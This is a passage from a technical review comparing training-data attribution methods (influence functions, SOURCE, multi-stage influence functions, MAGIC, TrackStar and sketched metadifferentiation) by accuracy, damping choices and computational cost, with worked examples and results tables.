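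Much of SOURCE's lead on the linear models could therefore come from damping, which Bae and colleagues' influence functions almost entirely lacked. Chaining segments cannot explain the lead, because SOURCE used only one segment for these models. The linear experiment is strong evidence that training length matters, but it provides little evidence about whether splitting training into segments helps.

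### The noisy test with better damping

Wang and colleagues repeated the noisy FashionMNIST test with a fairer baseline. They trained the same kind of network with the same settings, and gave the influence functions a damping of 0.10, derived from the length of each SOURCE segment. They tested influence functions and SOURCE with EK-FAC alone and then with ASTRA, the iterative solver that refines EK-FAC's estimate. The comparison used 100 queries and 5,000 retrained models.

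This experiment could show how much of SOURCE's lead remains once influence functions have sensible damping. But Wang and colleagues show the scores for this task only in a chart, and they do not rank the methods in the text or say whether ASTRA's usual improvement held.

ASTRA probably brings a smaller gain after a short run than after a long one, because a short run gives the flat directions less weight, so errors in their curvature do less harm. For example, suppose the true curvature in some direction is 0.01 and EK-FAC estimates 0.02. With the damping of 0.0052 that Wang and colleagues used for the longer FashionMNIST run, this error reduces the direction's weight by 40%. With a damping of 0.10, the reduction is only 8%.

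The solver should have worked well on this task. Wang and colleagues set its step size in proportion to the damping, so its steps were about twenty times as large as in the longer FashionMNIST run. With the listed settings, 200 iterations would remove more than 99% of the error even where EK-FAC's damped curvature is too large by a factor of two. If ASTRA made little difference here, it would not be because the solver had failed to converge.

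The damping of 0.10 was still too high for an influence function because it matches a single segment, while the whole run needs about 0.035. A direction with curvature 0.001 should have about 28 times the weight of one with curvature 1. The ratio is 11 with a damping of 0.10 and 29 with 0.035. The lower value is therefore the better choice for measuring what segments add in a short run.

### Training on a second dataset

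In the second setting, a model trains on one dataset and then on another, and the goal is to predict how examples from the first dataset affect the final model. This is harder because networks tend to lose what they learned from earlier data when they train on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Bae and colleagues tested this setting with two image collections.

| | RotatedMNIST | PACS |
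|---|---|---|
| First stage | Digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, 20 passes | Cartoons, photos and sketches, 30 passes |
| Second stage | Digits rotated by 30 degrees, 10 passes | Art paintings, 10 passes |
| Model | Small fully connected network | ResNet-50, a pretrained convolutional network |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Models retrained per subset | 20 | 20 |

The queries came from the second dataset, and the methods scored only the first-stage examples. For RotatedMNIST, for example, they estimated how the digits at other angles affect the classification of a digit rotated by 30 degrees. SOURCE used two segments, one for each stage. Influence functions and TRAK cannot represent stages, so Bae and colleagues gave them the two datasets combined.

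SOURCE again performed strongly compared with the other methods. On RotatedMNIST, it was also better than they were at finding first-stage images whose removal made the final model misclassify a digit.

The two tasks probably test different parts of the formula. With momentum, the effective learning rate on RotatedMNIST is 1, so 100 steps in the second stage would give ηK = 100. That would leave 37% of a first-stage displacement where the curvature is 0.01 and almost nothing where it is 0.1. On PACS the effective learning rate is 0.001, so a second stage of 1,000 steps would give ηK = 1 and leave 90% of a displacement where the curvature is 0.1.

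Forgetting should therefore matter a great deal on RotatedMNIST and much less on PACS, except in very sharply curved directions. But the low learning rate on PACS also leaves many directions unconverged after the first stage, and undamped influence functions do badly when this happens, even with only one dataset. So some of SOURCE's advantage on PACS may have the same cause as its advantage on the noisy data.

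### What combining the datasets leaves out

An influence function on the combined data treats the final parameters as the best fit to both datasets. It differs from SOURCE's two-stage formula in three ways:

- It measures the example's gradient at the end of the second stage, when the model may have moved far from where it was when it learned from that example.
- It uses one Hessian for both datasets, although only the second dataset's curvature determines how much of the first stage's effect survives.
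- It has no factor for the length of the second stage.

The first difference can reverse the sign of a prediction. Suppose a one-parameter model first trains to convergence on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, reaching their mean, 4. It then trains on 9, 11, 13 and 15, whose mean is 12, for 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and stops at 11.03. Without the 10, the first stage would end at 2 instead of 4. After the second stage, 12% of that gap remains, so removing the 10 lowers the final parameter by 0.24.

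| Method | Predicted shift from removing 10 |
|---|---|
| SOURCE | −0.20 |
| Exact unrolling | −0.18 |
| Influence function on the combined data | +0.13 |

The influence function gets the direction of the effect wrong. The parameter is above 10 at the end of the second stage, so the number 10 appears to lower it. In the actual run, that number raised the parameter during the first stage and had no effect afterwards. The influence function would be correct if the model had instead been trained to convergence on all eight numbers together.

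More damping cannot correct this sign, because damping changes only how much weight the gradient gets. Combining the datasets is a reasonable first baseline when only the final model is available. If the checkpoint from the end of the first stage is also available, there are better ways to build an influence function.

### Influence functions built for two stages

Chen, Si and colleagues (a different group from the one behind HYDRA) derived such a method in *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020), four years before SOURCE. They consider two cases. In the first, the second stage keeps the shared layers fixed and trains only new layers on top. A first-stage example then affects the final model by changing the shared layers, and the new layers adjust to that change.

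In the second case, the second stage also trains the shared layers. If it ran to convergence on a strictly convex loss, it would reach the same minimum from any starting point, and the first stage would have no influence at all. Chen and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the second-stage parameters θ close to the first-stage parameters θ₁. With a factor of ½ for convenience, the second stage minimises

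F(θ) + (α/2)‖θ − θ₁‖²,

where F is the loss on the second dataset. The actual training did not include this penalty. It stands in for the fact that fine-tuning starts at θ₁ and usually ends nearby.

At the minimum, ∇F(θ) + α(θ − θ₁) = 0. If removing a first-stage example shifts θ₁ by v, then differentiating this equation shows that the final parameters shift by

α (H₂ + αI)⁻¹ v,

where H₂ is the Hessian of F. Along a direction with curvature σ, a share α/(σ + α) of the first-stage shift survives. This factor does the same job as SOURCE's segment Jacobian, which keeps exp(−ηKσ). The two agree closely in flat directions if α = 1/(ηK). The table compares them for a second stage with ηK = 10.

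| Curvature σ | SOURCE | Two-stage influence function, α = 0.1 | Two-stage influence function, α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |

With a suitable α, the two-stage influence function approximates SOURCE fairly well except in sharply curved directions, where it retains too much of the first stage's influence. With a very small α, it treats a short second stage as if it were very long. The formula does not use the number of training steps, so the user has to choose α. For plain gradient descent, 1/(ηK) would be a natural choice.

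Chen and colleagues tested their scores by removing one first-stage image at a time and repeating both stages of training. In one experiment, a network first learned to tell birds from frogs in CIFAR-10 and then learned the other eight classes. In another, it learned the digits 0 to 3 and then the remaining six. They added up each image's scores over the second-stage test set and compared the total with the actual change in loss.

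| Task | Shared layers in the second stage | Correlation with actual change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed | 0.62 |
| Handwritten digits | Fixed | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained further | 0.40 |

On the digits, replacing every Hessian with the identity matrix lowered the correlation from 0.47 to 0.17, so curvature mattered a good deal. These correlations are not comparable with LDS values, because they concern the effect of removing a single example on the loss over an entire test set. The third row is the closest to Bae and colleagues' setting, and its correlation of 0.40 for single images suggests the method would have been a serious competitor.

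Chen and colleagues used the scores to clean data in one case, and the benefit was small. Removing the 10% of first-stage CIFAR-10 images scored as most harmful raised accuracy on the second task from 58.15% to 58.36%, while removing a random 10% lowered it to 58.08%.

In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to language models in which fine-tuning changes all the main layers. They kept the same kind of penalty and used EK-FAC to compute the inverse Hessian for each stage. Their method needs only the final checkpoint of each stage, and they applied it to a model with three billion parameters.

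In a check of whether the penalty was plausible, fine-tuning moved the weights of two language models by at most 8% of the size of the original weights. This supports the idea that the model stays near its starting point, but it does not determine α. A small overall movement can still erase most of a first-stage example's effect, because that effect is far smaller than 8% of the weights.

Their main test measured whether the scores could find sentences that state a fact the fine-tuned model is asked about. With damping of 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁶, the two-stage influence function found these sentences more reliably than an ordinary influence function computed from the fine-tuned model alone. At 10⁻⁴ the difference was small. The result supports separating the stages, but this test did not measure whether the scores predict what the model would do without those sentences.

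*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) also deals with training in stages, but it estimates the effect of a whole stage instead of individual examples. Its experiments measure the true effect by skipping a stage and starting the next one from the checkpoint saved before the skipped stage. This method could complement SOURCE by showing whether the first stage as a whole matters before anyone scores its examples.

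There appears to be no published comparison between SOURCE and a two-stage influence function, although a limited search could have missed one. Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE only with influence functions on the combined data. Bao and colleagues wanted to include SOURCE, but no implementation was available. Bergson now provides one, so the comparison is practical. RotatedMNIST would be a good first test because its second stage is long enough for the two formulas to give different estimates of how much the model forgets. The existing two-stage results show that SOURCE is better than ignoring the stages, but not whether it is better than an influence function that accounts for them.

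## What the extra computation buys

With C checkpoints, SOURCE takes about C times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function, because it repeats the same work at each checkpoint. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in their main benchmark, so SOURCE used roughly six times as much computation as the influence functions it outscored. The same computation could be used for other improvements, such as training more models and averaging their influence functions. For a single query, exact unrolling can now take about as much computation as SOURCE, and it predicts one particular training run far more accurately.

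### Passes, checkpoints and training runs

Computing an EK-FAC influence function takes three passes over the training data, two to fit the curvature and one to compute every example's gradient. Each pass takes about as much computation as one pass of training. SOURCE runs all three at every checkpoint, so six checkpoints require 18 passes. The variant that averages the parameters within each segment runs them once per segment, so three segments require nine.

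Neither version requires another training run, and both need only modest storage. For GPT-2, six checkpoints take about three gigabytes, Adam's running averages of squared gradients take about another three, and the EK-FAC matrices for three segments take about five. Scoring the data from only one stage of training takes slightly less computation because it needs fewer gradient passes.

The table shows this count for the FashionMNIST network, which trained for 20 passes. The count leaves out the original training run, which every method needs.

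| Method | Attribution passes | Extra training passes | Total | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, one model | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.30 |
| SOURCE with averaged parameters, one model | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.42 |
| SOURCE, one model | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0.46 |
| Influence functions, ten models | 30 | 180 | 210 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, ten models | 180 | 180 | 360 | 0.53 |

### More checkpoints or more models

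One SOURCE run did about as well as influence functions averaged over ten models, with less than a tenth of the computation. Most of the ensemble's computation goes into training the nine additional models. Influence functions with just two models would take 26 passes, more than SOURCE takes, and would probably score only about 0.36, based on the noise estimate from the earlier comparison of ensembles.

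Averaging the parameters gives three quarters of SOURCE's improvement over a single influence function with 40% of the additional passes. Running full SOURCE on ten models instead of one raises the score by another 0.07 but takes 20 times as much computation.

Ensembling takes much less computation when training is short, as in fine-tuning. Bae and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for only three passes, so each additional model takes six passes, three for training and three for its influence function. SOURCE takes 15 more passes than an influence function, which is enough for two more models. But ensembling may also help less in fine-tuning, because fine-tuned models all start from the same pretrained weights and so differ less from one another.

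It makes sense to set the influence function's damping from the length of training before trying extra checkpoints or ensembling. This takes no extra passes and would probably reduce the benefit of extra checkpoints. More accurate curvature, however, increases the benefit of ensembling, as Wang and colleagues found with the ASTRA solver.

### Replaying the training run with MAGIC

Exact unrolling used to require saving the parameters from every training step. *MAGIC*, by Ilyas and Engstrom, introduced a method that saves the training state at a few steps and repeats parts of the run to recover the rest. Training must be deterministic so that the repeated steps reproduce the original states.

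The backward pass works like the one in SGD-Influence, but it also tracks the optimiser's state. For Adam, this means tracking the running averages of gradients and squared gradients as well as the parameters. EleutherAI's *MAGIC Attribution* explains that the same pass can score every token separately if each token has its own weight.

Saving fewer training states takes less storage but more time, because some steps must be rerun. In a 288-step fine-tuning run of GPT-2, one copy of the state takes about 1.5 gigabytes, so saving every step would take 430 gigabytes. The simplest way to save less is to halve the run repeatedly. The algorithm keeps the state at the midpoint, processes the second half, then returns to the start and reruns the first half. It handles each half the same way and never holds more than about nine states at once.

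Quirke and colleagues added another strategy to Bergson that repeats fewer steps. It saves every 17th state during training. In the backward pass, it loads the last saved state, reruns the 17 steps that follow while keeping their states in memory, processes those steps in reverse, and then moves to the previous saved state.

| Strategy | Steps repeated | States stored | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
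| Save every step | 0 | 288 | 430 GB |
| Save every 17th step | About 270 | 17 on disk and 17 in memory | 25 GB of each |
| Repeated halving | About 900 | About 9 | 13 GB |

For a run of T steps, halving repeats a number of steps proportional to T log T and stores a number of states proportional to log T. The other strategy repeats fewer steps, in proportion to T, but stores more states, in proportion to √T. Each backward step also takes more computation than an ordinary training step. In practice, according to Ilyas and Engstrom, one query takes as much computation as three to five training runs.

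They also found MAGIC faster than EK-FAC and TRAK for one query on CIFAR-10, and described the two older methods as 20 to 100 times slower. This conflicts with the count of passes, since EK-FAC needs only three passes and the network trained for 12. The implementation probably explains the difference. The network comes from a project that trains CIFAR-10 classifiers in a few seconds, so computing a separate gradient for every example may be slow by comparison. EleutherAI's *Bergson Documentation* puts EK-FAC at one to two training runs, which is closer to the count. Passes are a reasonable guide to how computation grows, but the actual time depends heavily on the code.

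MAGIC also requires training to be smooth. A small change in an example's weight must not abruptly change the derivative, or no linear prediction will work. Standard training code often isn't smooth, and finding a version that is can take some effort. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the attribution from there, but this ignores the influence of the data used in those steps.

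For Adam, smoothing can mean adding a constant to the average squared gradient before taking its square root. Quirke and colleagues used a constant of 10⁻⁶ in their GPT-2 experiment. If gradients are about 0.0002 per weight, the size inferred earlier for another GPT-2 run, their squares are about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and the constant is 25 times as large. Adam then scales the updates to all weights almost equally and behaves much like gradient descent with momentum. Ilyas and Engstrom used only 10⁻⁸ for GPT-2 and still got near-perfect predictions when they removed little data, so heavy smoothing may not always be necessary.

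### Four methods on the same GPT-2 run

Quirke and colleagues compared MAGIC, SOURCE and two kinds of influence function on this 288-step run, using 50 queries and 400 retrained models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for four passes over WikiText in batches of 64. EleutherAI's *GPT 2 wikitext chunks*, the page for a public model from the MAGIC experiments, lists a training set of 4,608 sequences of 512 tokens.

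TrackStar, the fourth method, is an influence function for very large datasets. It compresses each gradient with a random projection, here to 1,024 numbers per module of the network, and scales the gradients to the same length. The estimates below are for the computation needed for all 50 queries. They use EleutherAI's figures for MAGIC, EK-FAC and TrackStar, and assume six checkpoints for SOURCE.

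| Method | LDS | 95% interval | Approximate cost in training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | ±0.005 | 150–250 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | ±0.039 | 5–12 |
| EK-FAC influence function | 0.257 | ±0.015 | 1–2 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | ±0.015 | 1–2 |

SOURCE scored 50% higher than the EK-FAC influence function, and the intervals are too narrow for the choice of retrained models to explain the difference. This confirmation comes from a separate group that used a different implementation and a model trained with Adam. The gain of 0.13 is close to the gain of 0.16 on FashionMNIST.

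Quirke and colleagues attribute TrackStar's lower score to compression, but scaling the gradients probably contributes too. Scaling makes an example with a very large gradient count no more than one with a tiny gradient. This can help when searching for relevant documents, but the LDS adds up scores, so their relative sizes matter.

### One fixed run or an average over runs

MAGIC's score is so much higher partly because it estimates a different quantity from SOURCE. Ilyas and Engstrom aim to predict what one particular training run would have produced with different data, so they keep the initial parameters and data order fixed when retraining. Bae and colleagues instead average the outcomes of several runs with different seeds, because SOURCE estimates an average effect.

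The evidence strongly suggests that the 400 models Quirke and colleagues retrained shared a seed, though they do not say so outright. Bergson removes an example by setting the weight of its loss to zero, which leaves the data order and the makeup of every batch unchanged. EleutherAI's *Training* describes the library's training code as deterministic. The MAGIC score of 0.983 is also hard to explain otherwise, because even a perfect prediction would have scored lower if the variance from random variation had exceeded about 3% of the variance due to the data.

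A simple model shows how much it could matter whether a method is tested on the average effect of removing data or on the effect in one run. Suppose the effect in each run is the average effect plus an effect specific to that run, whose variance is v times that of the average effect. The average effect then has a correlation of 1/√(1 + v) with the total effect in one run, so a perfect prediction of either has that correlation with the other. The table gives estimated scores for MAGIC and SOURCE on a test that measures the average effect without noise, assuming that SOURCE captures nothing specific to the run.

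| Variance specific to the run, v | MAGIC | SOURCE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

If v were 1, the gap would shrink from 0.60 to 0.15. For the question alone to explain the gap, v would have to be nearly 6. In this experiment v is probably much smaller than 1, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. Quirke and colleagues also describe their SOURCE score as comparable to the one Bae and colleagues reported, even though the earlier test averaged over seeds. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from errors in SOURCE.

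The training run was also difficult for SOURCE. If Quirke and colleagues copied the learning-rate schedule along with the other settings, the rate rose from almost zero to its peak during the first quarter of training, then fell to a tenth of that peak. SOURCE uses only the average learning rate within each segment, while MAGIC follows every step.

The share of data removed also affects the comparison, and Quirke and colleagues do not report it. Ilyas and Engstrom, whose setup they followed, removed between 1% and 20% and found that MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more. Bae and colleagues removed half. All these methods extrapolate linearly, so small removals are the most favorable test for exact derivatives. MAGIC's 0.983 is therefore not a reliable prediction of its accuracy with half the data removed.

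EleutherAI has published the models needed for a better comparison. They come from a GPT-2 run with a batch size of 8. Each set uses a different seed and contains models retrained without half of the data. Averaging the outcomes over these sets would test MAGIC on the question SOURCE was designed to answer.

MAGIC can also estimate the average effect if one repeats it for several training runs and averages the results. With v = 1, ten runs would raise its score from 0.70 to about 0.94, but each query would then take as much computation as 30 to 50 training runs.

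### How costs grow with the number of queries

MAGIC starts from the gradient of one query, so 50 queries need 50 backward passes through training. In the GPT-2 comparison, those passes take between a third and two thirds as much computation as retraining the 400 models used to test MAGIC.

SOURCE and EK-FAC influence functions reuse most of their computation across queries. They fit the curvature once, and they can use each training gradient for every query while it is in memory. For a sequence of 512 tokens, computing the gradient takes about 3,000 arithmetic operations per parameter, while the dot product for each query takes two. About 1,500 queries would double the computation in the gradient pass.

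Memory runs out sooner, because one query's vector for GPT-2 takes a third of a gigabyte, excluding the embeddings, so 100 queries need 34 gigabytes for each segment. Unless the vectors are compressed, a larger set must be split into groups, and each group needs new gradient passes. TrackStar and TRAK avoid these repeated passes by reusing compressed training gradients.

ASTRA falls between these cases because it runs its solver separately for each query. On the handwritten digits, the solver for an influence function adds the equivalent of about eight passes per query. This is manageable for a few queries, but a hundred queries add about 800 passes.

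For a single query, whether MAGIC or SOURCE needs less compute depends on how many passes over the data training took. SOURCE's 18 passes equal 0.9 of a training run for the FashionMNIST network and 4.5 runs for the four-pass GPT-2 model. For a model trained on its data only once, they equal 18 runs, while MAGIC still needs three to five. Fitting the curvature on a small sample would reduce SOURCE's compute to about six runs, since only the gradient passes must cover all the data. MAGIC's exact unrolling can therefore need less compute than SOURCE for single-pass training, provided that there are very few queries and the training code supports it.

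A query can be a single test example or an entire benchmark. One backward pass can attribute the average loss over a benchmark because the average is a single number. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens by training a small set of added weights, then used MAGIC to score every training token for its effect on a biosecurity benchmark. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the benchmark loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The attribution took the same number of backward passes as it would have for a single question, but it could not show which tokens mattered for which question.

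### Sketched metadifferentiation

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses combined queries to approximate each query's separate scores as well. Because differentiation is linear, running MAGIC on a weighted sum of query gradients gives the same weighted sum of the queries' scores. The method runs MAGIC on a small number B of these sums and approximates each query's scores by the closest combination of the B results.

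Finding the closest combination requires the dot product of each result with every query's unknown scores. One extra pass forward through training gives these dot products for all queries at once. It computes how the final parameters would move if each example's weight changed in proportion to its entry in the result. The dot product of this movement with a query's gradient equals the dot product of the result with that query's scores.

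Suppose there are two training examples, and their exact scores are (2, 1) for one query and (2, −1) for another. Running MAGIC on the sum of the two query gradients gives (4, 0). For both queries, the multiple of (4, 0) closest to the exact scores is (2, 0), which matches the first example's score but loses the second's, where the queries differ.

The results then depend on which sums are measured, and Chen and colleagues propose two rules for choosing them. MAGE chooses the sums with the largest combined gradients, which keeps the total squared error in the scores small. But a few queries with very large scores can dominate that error, while the LDS gives every query equal weight. SPELL therefore estimates the size of each query's scores as it goes and adjusts the sums so that all queries count about equally.

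On CIFAR-10, with 500 queries and 50 sums, MAGE had a lower relative error than SPELL (0.49 against 0.84) but also a lower LDS (0.24 against 0.34). The next table shows the LDS for 500 queries after removing 1% of the data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 92 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. All retraining used a fixed seed.

| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | TinyStories |
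|---|---|---|---|
| Full MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Random sums | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Directions chosen using the exact scores | 50 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

SPELL used a tenth of full MAGIC's backward passes and kept less than two fifths of its LDS. The last row shows that a better rule for choosing the sums could add only a little. The main limit is that different queries depend on different training examples, so 50 patterns cannot describe all 500 queries well.

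These scores are no better than those of methods that need far less computation. SPELL with 50 sums takes as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs, plus 50 forward passes, and scored 0.39 on TinyStories. SOURCE reached the same score on WikiText with the equivalent of perhaps 5 to 12 runs. The two tasks differ, and Chen and colleagues compared their rules only with other ways of choosing the sums, so a direct test could give a different result. For now, sketching looks most useful when one needs scores for all the queries and can run at least one backward pass for every five of them. If only some of the queries matter, running full MAGIC on those is better.

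The same experiments show that MAGIC's sensitivity to the amount of data removed depends on the task. Removing 5% of the data instead of 1% lowered its LDS from 0.91 to 0.78 on CIFAR-10, but made almost no difference on TinyStories.

### Choosing a method

Someone who already suspects one or two groups of examples doesn't need an attribution method. Retraining without each group takes one run per group, shows the effect on every query at once, and involves no linear extrapolation. Repeating it with several seeds gives the average effect. Attribution is worthwhile when the influential examples are unknown, or when there are too many candidates to test separately.

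Quirke and colleagues generally recommend the method closest to exact unrolling that one has the resources to run. This is good advice for explaining one particular model. MAGIC is a sensible choice for this purpose if one controls the training code and either has only a few queries or can combine them into one measurement. EleutherAI has tested Bergson's training code on models with up to seven billion parameters. The advice is less convincing for predicting an average over new training runs, because exact scores from one run include effects that the next run may not repeat.

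SOURCE suits that second purpose when there are many queries and training another model would take a lot of computation. It needs several checkpoints and a record of the optimiser's settings and state. The case for it is strongest when training stopped early or had several stages. If a stage is short and takes little computation to repeat, as in much fine-tuning, training a few extra models and using well-damped influence functions may be a better use of the same computation.

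Developers often release only the final weights, as with the Llama and Qwen language models. Neither SOURCE nor MAGIC can then trace behaviour back to the original training data. An EK-FAC influence function still works if the data are available, and published values for the learning rate and number of steps are enough for a rough estimate of its damping. ASTRA can improve the result for a few important queries, especially in a convolutional network. For a very large dataset with a steady stream of queries, TrackStar's compressed gradients may be the only practical option, though they lose some accuracy.

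Anyone who fine-tunes such a model can still save checkpoints of their own run. SOURCE and MAGIC then work as usual for the fine-tuning data, with the released weights as the starting point.
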